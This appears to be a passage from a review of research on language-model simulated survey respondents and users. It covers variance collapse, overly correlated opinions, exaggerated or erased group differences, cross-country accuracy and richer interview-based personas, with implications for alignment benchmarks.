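Four fifths of the variance among real people is disagreement that their personas do not explain. Gemini kept less than a third of this disagreement, and GPT-5-mini kept less than a fifth. The persona explained 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini as it does among real people, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini. In Gemini, this increase made up for most of the lost disagreement, so the model kept 87 per cent of the total variance and would do fairly well on a test that measured only the total.

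Results for individual questions vary widely around these averages. When asked about their interest in politics, 80 per cent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 per cent of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested", compared with 33 per cent of real people. A fifth of real respondents said they had no interest at all, but almost no simulated respondents did. However, both models' answers varied more than real people's on whether children should learn obedience. The variance explained by the persona alone was about 1.2 times the total variance among real respondents, so the models had turned a moderate difference between kinds of people into an extreme one.

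People also answer surveys carelessly, and a simulation need not copy this. Suchecki and Florès calculated what share of the variance in human answers would have to be noise for people to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini once that noise was removed. For a typical question, the share was more than three quarters. That much measurement error would make the survey nearly useless, so noise can explain only part of the gap.

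*The Persona Fidelity Gap* examines what people like, which is closer than survey answers are to the preferences that alignment benchmarks use. The study used the histories of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers to place each person in a mathematical space where people with similar tastes are near one another. It then placed simulated users in the same space according to their reactions to a sample of products. Some simulated users had free-form personas, while others had personas based on a real reviewer's history.

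Grounding reduced the distance between the simulated and real distributions about thirtyfold, but still only 4.6 to 9.4 per cent of real users had a grounded persona in their neighbourhood. The simulated users were also too similar to one another. Their average similarity within a group was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users, where 1 means that two users' tastes point in the same direction. Results were similar for two open models and four sets of products.

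The same personas did well on a more familiar test, ranking items correctly 72 to 85 per cent of the time. A benchmark's builders could therefore check their simulated users item by item, find good agreement with real people and not notice that most kinds of user were missing.

### Why the answers cluster

We should expect any good predictor's answers to vary somewhat less than people's real answers. A persona explains about 19 per cent of the variance in the European respondents' answers. If a model gave every persona the average answer of the real people who fit it, its answers would have only 19 per cent of the human variance. Those answers would be the best available guesses about individuals, but they would represent the population poorly.

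Suchecki and Florès argue that language models behave somewhat like such a predictor. They estimated the average human answer for each profile and corrected for each model's overall tendency to answer too high or too low. GPT-5-mini's corrected answer was closer to the estimated average than the real person's answer was in 62 per cent of cases, and Gemini's was closer in 57 per cent.

This explanation is incomplete, though. If the models gave the exact average answer for each persona, the persona would explain 0.192 units of variance, but it explains 0.468 and 0.617 in the two models. The models' answers also correlate only moderately with the estimated averages, at 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.59 for Gemini. So much of the difference between simulated personas does not match differences between the real people who fit them. Something else must be exaggerating the personas' influence as well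 as suppressing the variation around them. Researchers have examined three possible causes: post-training, the tendency to give the most likely answer, and excessive reliance on the persona.

#### Post-training

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, often includes preference training. In theory, preference training can turn a 60/40 split of opinion into 98/2. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested this by using different methods to train models on the same pool of World Values Survey respondents. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the recorded answers, barely changed the spread of answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, also barely changed it when used with a sparse reward. DPO, a simplified form of preference training, reduced it substantially. Answers varied least in a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, where the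 spread was half that of the human answers.

This fits the mathematics of the two methods, since the loss in imitation training is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as people do, while DPO rewards the model for favouring the majority's answer. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of training method can cause variance collapse, but it does not establish that DPO or a similar method caused the collapse in Gemini or GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès consider post-training a plausible cause in those models but did not test it.

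#### Giving the most likely answer

Simulated users may disagree less because the model always outputs the most likely answer, even if its probabilities are about right. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent probability to "agree" and 40 per cent to "disagree" for each of 1,000 personas. All 1,000 will agree, when about 400 should have disagreed.

A setting called temperature controls how the model chooses among the options. If the model gives option k a probability p_k, then at temperature T it chooses that option with a probability proportional to p_k^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a temperature near 0 almost always selects the most likely option, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If the model's probabilities were accurate, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 would restore the missing 400.

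Raising the sampling temperature recovered very little of the missing disagreement. When *The Limits of Simulated Societies* raised Tulu 3's temperature from 0 to 1, only 3.7 per cent of answers changed, and the ratio of simulated to human spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The model apparently gave the less common answers very little probability. The study did not try temperatures above 1. Peng and colleagues tried several temperatures and several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

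Other experiments found that raising the temperature does help. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine experiments from operations management in over four million exchanges with language models. Higher temperatures widened the distribution of answers and brought it closer to the human one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures increased variance and reduced the number of survey questions on which nearly all answers were the same. They also produced more invalid answers, so the study used a temperature of 0.9.

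The results conflict less than they seem to, because a distribution can widen when users differ more from one another or when each user answers more randomly. Telling these apart requires asking the same questions more than once. Suchecki and Florès put the same 15 questions to 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas three times, at a temperature of 1. The variation between repeated answers was only 12 per cent of the human variance that personas leave unexplained. A higher temperature would presumably have added more variation within each simulated user, whereas the differences between real people who share a profile mostly persist from one week to the next.

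Raising the temperature can also make a correct average wrong, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out. If a model gives options 1, 2 and 3 on a three-point scale probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the average is 1.4. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 52, 28 and 20 per cent. The variance rises from 0.44 to 0.61, but the average also moves to almost 1.7, towards the middle of the scale.

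#### Treating the persona as decisive

The models in Suchecki and Florès's study relied heavily on whichever attribute most resembled the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, the persona's rating of "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62 per cent of the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers and 54 per cent in Gemini's, compared with 25 per cent among real people, whose country was a better predictor. Few simulated people care about nature without feeling personally responsible for the climate, though many real people do.

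Suchecki and Florès tested this dependence by removing the three most influential attributes for each question from 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas. About half the variation explained by the persona disappeared. The answers became less varied, with the share giving the most common answer rising from 45 to 55 per cent on average. GPT-5-mini relied more on some of the remaining attributes and otherwise moved towards a standard answer. Given an incomplete persona, it did not produce the range of answers that real people with that profile would give.

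Rewarding a model for staying in character may make the problem worse. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared personas described as high or low on various traits, and found that models which followed the descriptions more closely also exaggerated the gaps between them. The easiest way to keep the high group above the low group is to push them towards opposite ends of the scale. In the open model Qwen3-32B, the average gap was 13.7 standard deviations, partly because each group varied so little. Ignoring the persona does not help either, since MiniMax-M2-Her followed its descriptions poorly and its population was the furthest of all from human behaviour. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding more and more detail to the descriptions also reduced the diversity of behaviour.

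PERSONA and FSPO also let the persona determine a simulated user's preferences, PERSONA through fixed labels and FSPO through expanded descriptions. PERSONA stores a single preference for each persona and question, so that preference has no variance.

### Opinions that fit together too well

A synthetic population can have the right spread of answers on every question and still have answers that are too strongly correlated across questions. Suppose half of all people support a carbon tax and half support more spending on veterans' health care. If the correlation between the two opinions is 0.2, then 60 per cent of people either support both or oppose both. If it is 0.8, 90 per cent do. Each question has the same average and variance in both populations, but in the second, a person's view on the tax strongly predicts their view on veterans' spending. Personalisation methods that infer a user's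 tastes from a few choices would therefore be much easier to apply to the second population.

Political scientists have long observed that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is mainly found among those who follow politics closely. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) examined whether the opinions of simulated populations are as loosely connected. They gave each persona the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real respondent to one of three US surveys. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, simulated all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol simulated one.

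Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among people. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance, and simulated members of the same party differed less than real ones in every case. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, did worst on every measure.

That last comparison is not entirely fair. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one go, so its earlier answers could influence the later ones. But this cannot be the whole explanation for excessive consistency, because Suchecki and Florès put each question in a separate exchange and found the same problem. They measured it with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains:

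participation ratio = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_n²).

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the n questions, and measures how much of the variation follows one pattern. The ratio is n if the questions are all uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. For the carbon tax and veterans' care, it is 1.92 when the correlation is 0.2 and 1.22 when it is 0.8. For the 15 European questions, it was 9.67 among real people, 5.31 for GPT-5-mini and 5.03 for Gemini. Gemini's answers kept more of the total variance than GPT-5-mini's but followed slightly fewer patterns.

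Bang and colleagues cite similar findings from other studies. Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' views were too strongly correlated across questions, and that DPO only partly fixed this. Chidichimo and colleagues found that models answer "too consistently". In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

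Random answers weaken correlations, so noise can make this problem look solved too. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to hold mixed views, and several kinds of life story. These lowered the correlations on Qwen, but mainly by making each simulated user less consistent when asked again. When one of the surveys questioned people a second time after ten days, 8.1 per cent of their answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale. For Qwen's simulated users, the figure was 14.9 to 18.1 per cent, even though no time had passed. When Bang and colleagues forced these users to answer more consistently, the excessive correlations came back.

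Their own method gives each persona some lasting differences from its party's typical views. A simulated Democrat might be more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy but more liberal on banking. They assigned these differences at random, with more for personas who pay little attention to politics, and adjusted the overall answers to match human totals for each party. On the survey with the ten-day follow-up, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level, close to the 1.06 they found when comparing two samples of real people. The simulated users' consistency was 95 per cent of the human level.

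This supports the idea that simulations lack stable differences between people with the same profile. When Bang and colleagues replaced the quirks with irrelevant details in the same format, such as hobbies and daily routines, the error in the correlations was larger in 99 per cent of comparisons. Random quirks can make a population more realistic without making any simulated user a better copy of a particular person, and Bang and colleagues do not claim that quirks make individual copies better.

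A Gaussian copula, a statistical model with no understanding of language, is a useful comparison for simulated users. It is fitted to a human survey, using how often people chose each answer to each question and how answers to different questions correlate. To create an artificial respondent, it draws random numbers with those correlations and converts each into an answer, so that every answer comes up as often as it did among people. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared this method with 47 text-generating language models. The human data were 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their work, and the language models received 100 of these employees' profiles.

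Each artificial sample received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it reproduced the distribution of answers, the pattern of correlations and several other statistical properties of the human data. The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. A copula fitted to the 163 employees outside the sample scored 0.824, which is about the same given the uncertainty. Across ten language model product lines, the latest release scored clearly below an earlier one in five and clearly above in none.

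The score's correlation component compares the pattern of correlations but not their strength, so a simulation that doubled every correlation would lose nothing on that component. The score could therefore miss the excess correlation that Bang and colleagues measured. A second sample of 100 real people scored below the best language models, which shows that the score cannot establish that a model is as good as human data when there are so few respondents.

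Language models did worse in another comparison, which used a different measure. Suchecki and Florès describe work by Kumagae and Kaneko, who checked how close each real respondent in two US surveys was to the nearest simulated one, comparing all their answers together. All six language models did worse than a Gaussian copula. Under the main settings, they also did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring correlations between answers.

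A copula cannot replace simulated users in an alignment benchmark, because it can only generate answers to questions that people have already answered, and a benchmark needs preferences between new responses. But where human answers exist, builders can fit a copula to some of the respondents and check whether their simulated users resemble the remaining respondents more closely than the copula does.

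## How simulations distort the differences between groups and countries

A simulated population can misrepresent a group by exaggerating a real difference between that group and others, by erasing one, or by giving the group a view that most of its members don't hold. All three errors can occur in the same population, sometimes on the same question.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives examples from a survey about everyday habits. City residents kept their windows open longer than county residents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but the simulation predicted a difference of only 0.07. It also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations. They actually kept them open longer, by 0.11, possibly because of access to air conditioning. The simulation still did fairly well overall,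 predicting which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of the four group comparisons.

### How a label can bring out a stereotype

People seldom state their identity when they write online. A farmer who posts about solar panels probably doesn't mention being a farmer, while an article about farmers' views on them uses the word repeatedly. Much of the text that a model associates with "farmer" therefore comes from other people writing about farmers. A persona that names a group may make the model repeat what outsiders commonly say about that group instead of what its members say.

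*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests that claim on four language models, in studies with 3,200 people covering 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

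Wang and colleagues also argue that training flattens groups because it rewards a model for probable answers, which favours one typical member over a range of people. Here, "flattening" means making members of a group too similar to one another. Other researchers use the word for making different groups too similar, which is a separate problem.

Models may understate the variety within some groups more than others. Psychologists have observed that people tend to see socially dominant groups as more varied than subordinate ones. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (Lee, Lai and Montgomery, 2023) tested ChatGPT for the same bias and found that its texts about Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans.

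Cheng and colleagues, whom Bang and colleagues cite, offer a way to detect stereotyping in longer answers. They call a simulation a caricature if its text differs recognisably from the model's default answer and the difference mainly exaggerates features of the persona, with little about the topic. GPT-4 was most prone to this when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Perhaps such topics give a model little to write about except the persona. If so, avoiding contested values, as FSPO's questions on travel and cooking do, does not protect a benchmark from stereotypes.

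Political labels have an especially strong effect on simulated opinions. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that language models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes when estimating people's opinions, and found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. The models also performed poorly on rarer subgroups. They may therefore give a Republican who is young, Black or an immigrant much the same opinions as other simulated Republicans.

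A label can also have too little effect. *DOCKET* (2026) tested whether models could write the comments that different groups send to US government agencies about proposed rules. Assigning a model to a group barely changed its comments. The models agreed most with government and industry, and they spread their comments almost evenly over a rule's provisions, while people concentrated on a few. *DOCKET* attributes the label's weak effect to the restrictive style of official comments and to training data that contain more realistic examples of how groups answer surveys than of how they write comments. In an alignment benchmark, a persona that strongly affects multiple-choice answers might therefore hardly change what a simulated user writes in a conversation.

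### Errors in polls of Americans

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared its own high-quality surveys of real people with synthetic polls, whose simulated respondents were digital twins with detailed profiles. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau et al., 2026) concludes that the synthetic polls estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the synthetic polls tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

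Both tendencies matter for pluralism. When nearly everyone in a simulated group gives the same answer, the group has no minority whose needs a method could neglect. An average over all users can also hide errors concentrated in particular groups, since a benchmark can represent most people reasonably well while misrepresenting Black adults.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, measured these errors by writing personas for 1,500 US adults who had answered its survey and having several language models answer as those people. According to results quoted by the statistics website FlowingData (2025), the overall shares for approval of Donald Trump and voting intention were off by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. In a follow-up report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*,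 Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) reported an average error of more than 10 points for subgroups, even though the best overall estimate of Trump's approval was off by only about 4.

The errors were larger for minorities. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an average error of roughly 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents, and up to 30 points for small subgroups. According to Futurism, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump, already a common view in the group, by 15 points.

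Some of these errors are better established than others. A representative sample of 1,500 US adults would include about 180 Black respondents, enough to estimate an evenly split opinion to within about 7 points, so chance in the human survey is unlikely to explain a 15-point error. The same sample would include only a handful of Pacific Islanders, so much of the 30-point error that FlowingData reports for them could come from the human data.

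### When ignoring the groups is more accurate

A simulation that exaggerates the differences between groups can be less useful than knowing nothing about the groups. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B prefer a response, and the groups are equal in size. Someone who knew only the overall figure would guess 50 per cent for both groups and miss each by 10 points. The table compares that guess with four simulations, all of which get the overall figure right.

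| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average error for a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | +20 points | n/a |
| Topline used for both groups | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Gap slightly exaggerated | 65% | 35% | +30 points | 5 points |
| Gap greatly exaggerated | 75% | 25% | +50 points | 15 points |
| Gap erased | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Gap reversed | 40% | 60% | −20 points | 20 points |

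More generally, suppose a group's real share differs from the topline by d points and the simulation multiplies that difference by k. The simulation then misses the group's share by

|k − 1| × d points,

while the topline misses it by d points. So a simulation with an accurate topline does worse than ignoring the groups if it more than doubles a difference (k above 2) or reverses it (k below 0). Shrinking a difference never makes it worse than the topline.

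Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, reports that three leading language models' answers for different groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models answered questions from ten high-quality surveys of people in the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The personas described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

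The calculation above shows that the models could not have done this badly just by shrinking the differences. They must also have reversed some differences, more than doubled others, or got the overall answers wrong. Ratto's comparison uses the real survey average, so errors in a model's overall answers also count against it.

Models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They rarely identified which groups differed most. On particular questions, they erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. One possible reason is that people often discuss political and moral opinions online in terms of groups, but have less reason to write about how long someone on a low income waits for an appointment.

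Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models also misrepresented the same group in different ways, even on the same question. Switching a benchmark to another model could therefore change which groups appear well served, even if the personas stayed the same.

The topline is a harder standard to beat on some questions than on others. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measured how many real members of a group researchers would have to poll to learn as much about the group's opinion as they could from the topline. In new polls broken down by party, the answer was 11 people. In the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey, it was 36, averaged over 20 demographic and political groups. When opinion is evenly split, random samples of those sizes have standard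 errors of about 15 and 8 points, so neither gives a precise estimate. The topline is less informative about parties because Democrats and Republicans differ more from it than most demographic groups do.

That leaves more room for a model to help. The paper put the real topline in the prompt and asked models to estimate each party's answers. Estimates from two open models, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.8-27B, were as informative as polling 14 and 20 people respectively, compared with 11 for the topline alone. Estimates from the three smallest open models were only as informative as polling 3 to 9 people, so their adjustments made a correct topline less informative. The successful models started from a real survey result, which a benchmark of preferences between new responses normally lacks.

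### How far models exaggerate

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, directly measured how much simulations exaggerate group differences. They gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3) ten attitude questions from the GSS and personas based on real respondents, with details including age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. For the three questions whose answers have a natural order, they compared the share of variance explained by group membership in people's answers with the share in the simulated answers. A second measure, which covered all ten questions, also typically showed exaggeration in both Claude models.

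Their most extreme example is confidence in banks, where the models produced a political divide that barely exists among real people. In each of seven political categories, between 13 and 24 per cent of real respondents had "a great deal" of confidence. Political views explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variance among real people, but up to about 67 per cent in the simulations. The models also greatly exaggerated a real divide over whether men should work while women care for the home. On that question, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variance among people and 60 to 69 per cent in the models.

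Most exaggerations were smaller. When the models gave one answer per persona, group membership typically explained 3 to 8 percentage points more of the variance than it does among people, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is compatible with Kennedy and colleagues' finding that larger models generally perform better. In Chen and colleagues' US data, for example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama predicted individuals better than the 8-billion-parameter one but also relied more on their group.

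Chen and colleagues also considered a team using the simulation to find the group that holds an attitude most strongly. Sonnet typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups 2.3 times as large as the real one, and it picked the wrong group as the highest in half of the comparisons. If Sonnet exaggerated each group's difference from the topline by the same factor, its group estimates would be less accurate than using the topline for every group.

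However, the small simulated sample may explain part of the wider gap. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, or about 14 for each political category. If we drew 14 people from each of seven categories, and everyone had the same 20 per cent chance of giving a particular answer, the highest and lowest categories would still differ by nearly 30 points on average by chance. Chen and colleagues took the human gaps from the full survey, where chance matters far less. Small samples would also make it easy to pick the wrong group.

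This objection does not explain the models' result on banks, where political views explained 67 per cent of the variance. In a sample of 100 divided into seven categories, chance would make them appear to explain only about 6 per cent. The evidence for strong political stereotyping is therefore better than the evidence that models typically double the gap between groups.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

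*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that 29 per cent reached positive conclusions. Ratto's results help explain why the evidence is mixed. A study of party politics and a study of access to health care could use the same model and personas but reach opposite conclusions about whether simulations exaggerate group differences.

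The response format also matters. Political views strongly affected the multiple-choice answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment, while assigning a group hardly changed the written comments in DOCKET. Some of the disagreement is only about wording, since the same simulation can understate the variety within groups and exaggerate the gaps between them.

Asking models for percentages instead of individual answers brings the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one but does not reliably remove stereotypes. Bang and colleagues cite a finding by Meister and colleagues that models describe the distribution of a group's opinions better than they simulate its members. Chen and colleagues tried a similar method, having models give a probability for every answer. On the US questions, the difference between the overall simulated and human distributions fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023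 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet both Claude models exaggerated the influence of groups slightly more than when they gave single answers, which a builder who checked only the overall distribution would miss.

### Simulating people in 63 countries

Benchmarks that claim to cover many cultures need simulations that work outside North America. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 16 questions from the World Values Survey on subjects such as corruption, immigration, science and religion. The human data came from 91,774 people in 63 countries. Each persona included a respondent's country, age group, sex, education and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

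The comparison included a simple lookup table built from half of the human respondents. It predicts each person's answer as the most common one among respondents with the same characteristics, or among a broader group if too few respondents match. The table below shows how often each method predicted the exact answer and its average miss in points. The average misses cover only questions with ordered answers, whose scales are generally longer in the World Values Survey.

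| | US: exact answer | US: average miss | 63 countries: exact answer | 63 countries: average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 0.54 | 38.8% | 1.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.57 | 17.0% | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.60 | 23.6% | 1.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 0.68 | 17.9% | 2.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 0.59 | 24.9% | 1.83 |

When only exact answers were counted, three of the four models came within 3 points of the lookup table on the US questions, but all four were 14 to 22 points behind it on the international ones. This scoring may exaggerate the decline, because many of the international questions use a ten-point scale, where answering 9 instead of 10 counts as a complete miss.

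Measured by average miss, however, the models did not fall further behind the lookup table outside the United States. Their average miss was 6 to 26 per cent larger than the table's in the United States, and 5 to 18 per cent larger across the 63 countries. This measure somewhat favours the models, because the table chooses the most common answer, which suits exact matching better than minimising distance. Still, the decline in exact accuracy alone can't show that the models represent other countries less well.

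Even when given a person's country and a few facts about them, no model predicted their answers better than a table of what similar people usually say. In a check on the international questions, reversing the order of the answer options changed 14 per cent of Sonnet's predictions and 23 per cent of Haiku's. On the US questions, it changed about 10 per cent of Sonnet's and about 11 per cent of Haiku's.

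On the international questions too, the models produced some large gaps between groups whose real answers were similar. One question asked whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, or people should provide for themselves. Real people at different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Sonnet's simulated people differed by 74. Overall, 28 per cent of Sonnet's comparisons on these questions showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less.

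Small samples are a bigger problem for comparisons between countries. The experiment sampled 1,458 person-question pairs, which average fewer than two people per question in each country, so a country's simulated average depends heavily on who happened to be sampled. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how well models predict the answers of people around the world than about how much the models exaggerate differences between particular countries.

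Models can also underestimate how much living in a country influences a person's views when the persona names the country alongside more specific information. This happened on Suchecki and Florès's question about responsibility for climate change.

### Language and the amount of text online

GlobalOpinionQA, which researchers at Anthropic released in 2023, contains 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Without a persona, the company's model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to consider a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the model's answers closest to those of that language's speakers.

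A translated prompt can produce text that looks culturally appropriate. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) analysed 89,253 texts about 18 occupations, written by 12 language models in English, French and Chinese. Translating the texts made their source language substantially harder to identify, and hiding names made it harder again. This shows a problem with judging simulated users by how authentic they seem, although the texts were not survey answers. A simulated user with a Chinese name who writes fluent Chinese may still have preferences that are uncommon in China.

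The GlobalOpinionQA results are consistent with the idea that models better represent countries with more text online. But those results concern a model's default opinions, and a model whose answers resemble Americans' could still simulate people elsewhere accurately when asked. Countries with more text online also tend to be richer, and their residents may have more in common with the people who train and test the models.

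Sorensen and colleagues also used GlobalOpinionQA questions to compare Llama 2 with people. Before tuning, the model's answers were almost as close to those of Japanese respondents as to those of Americans. Japanese text is plentiful online, however, so this result is weak evidence about poorly documented countries. Chen and colleagues covered a wider range of 63 countries but did not compare accuracy between countries with more and less online text.

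A direct test would measure how much the model's error for each country exceeds that of a lookup table built from the country's own survey answers. It would then check whether this extra error rises as the amount of online text about a country falls, among countries with similar incomes and with enough simulated people in each. Without the lookup table, errors caused by wide disagreement within a country could be mistaken for the effect of too little training text about it.

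## How far richer personas and survey training improve the simulation

Many simulations that misrepresent people use personas with only a few facts. A language model given only someone's age, sex, education and party cannot distinguish that person from anyone else with the same profile. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of a US health and nutrition survey, where demographic categories leave out people's food preferences, cooking skills and metabolism. If this missing detail causes much of the error, richer personas should reduce it.

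Accurate simulated users would be valuable because they could be reused and could represent people whom preference datasets leave out. PRISM, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, includes only nine people from India and one from Brazil. Simulations have also had some success in predicting differences, which matter most when a benchmark compares methods. Survey experiments show different versions of a text to different people, and *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) cites research in which language models predicted the results of such experiments about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of thousands of lay people.

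### Interviewing a thousand people

The most thorough test of richer personas comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 US adults, each of whom spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It asked a fixed list of questions about their lives and views on society, and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the team could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

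The first version of the study used GPT-4o to simulate the participants. In its best-known result, which Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* repeats, simulations based on the interviews predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and also measures how well the simulations reproduce the sample as a whole.

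A ratio like 85 per cent overstates how well a simulation predicts individuals. A program that gives everyone the sample's most common answer to each question matches 59.3 per cent of participants' answers. Participants matched 79.5 per cent of their own answers after two weeks, so the program is 75 per cent as accurate as they are, even though it ignores individual differences. On a stricter scale, where this program scores 0 and the participants score 100, Claude scores 5 with demographic personas, 50 with the interview, and 67 with the interview and survey answers together. Survey answers alone did as well as the interview alone.

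| | Demographic personas | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers on the General Social Survey | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% after two weeks |
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
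| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 after two weeks |

The richer personas closed about half of the gap on most of these measures. The variance of answers rose from about half of the human level to three quarters. The simulated users also matched the individuals they represented more closely. With demographic personas, they agreed with a simulation that had no persona 75 per cent of the time and with their real counterparts 61 per cent of the time. With the richer personas, the figures were 64 and 73 per cent. The amount of information can't be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues' digital twins had 500 answers each and still stayed closer to the generic model than to their own humans. One difference is that Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies,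 whereas Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys covered many of the same subjects as the questions they held back.

The team withheld the answers that the simulations had to predict and removed 27 questions that closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. A chatbot user may ask about something the interview didn't cover, and a simulated user would then have much less information to draw on.

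Richer personas did not help predict people's behavior in the economic games. Simulated choices correlated less strongly with real ones when personas were based on interviews or survey answers (0.45 to 0.50) than when they were based on demographics (0.56). Richer personas may also fail to help predict which of two chatbot responses someone will choose, since that too is a choice rather than a reported attitude, though the stakes are very different.

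The five experiments bear more directly on benchmarks because each compares two conditions, as a benchmark compares two methods. Even with the richest personas, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the real one. The simulations were much better at distinguishing large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. A benchmark with the same errors would put methods in roughly the right order but greatly overstate the gains. Five experiments are too few to establish a general pattern.

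Much shorter interviews might work nearly as well. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7 per cent, so most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it. Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour.

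### Reusing earlier survey answers

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) built personas from an existing long-running survey of Europeans aged 50 and over. For respondents in France, Germany and Spain, it compared personas containing seven demographic facts with personas that added the person's other answers, about 175 in all, on subjects such as health, work and money. A language model used each kind of persona to predict answers about financial risk, financial knowledge and planning for the future.

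The demographic personas gave answers too close to the average. On questions about finance and arithmetic, they also made fewer mistakes than real people and seldom answered "don't know". The survey-anchored personas had the same faults to a lesser degree.

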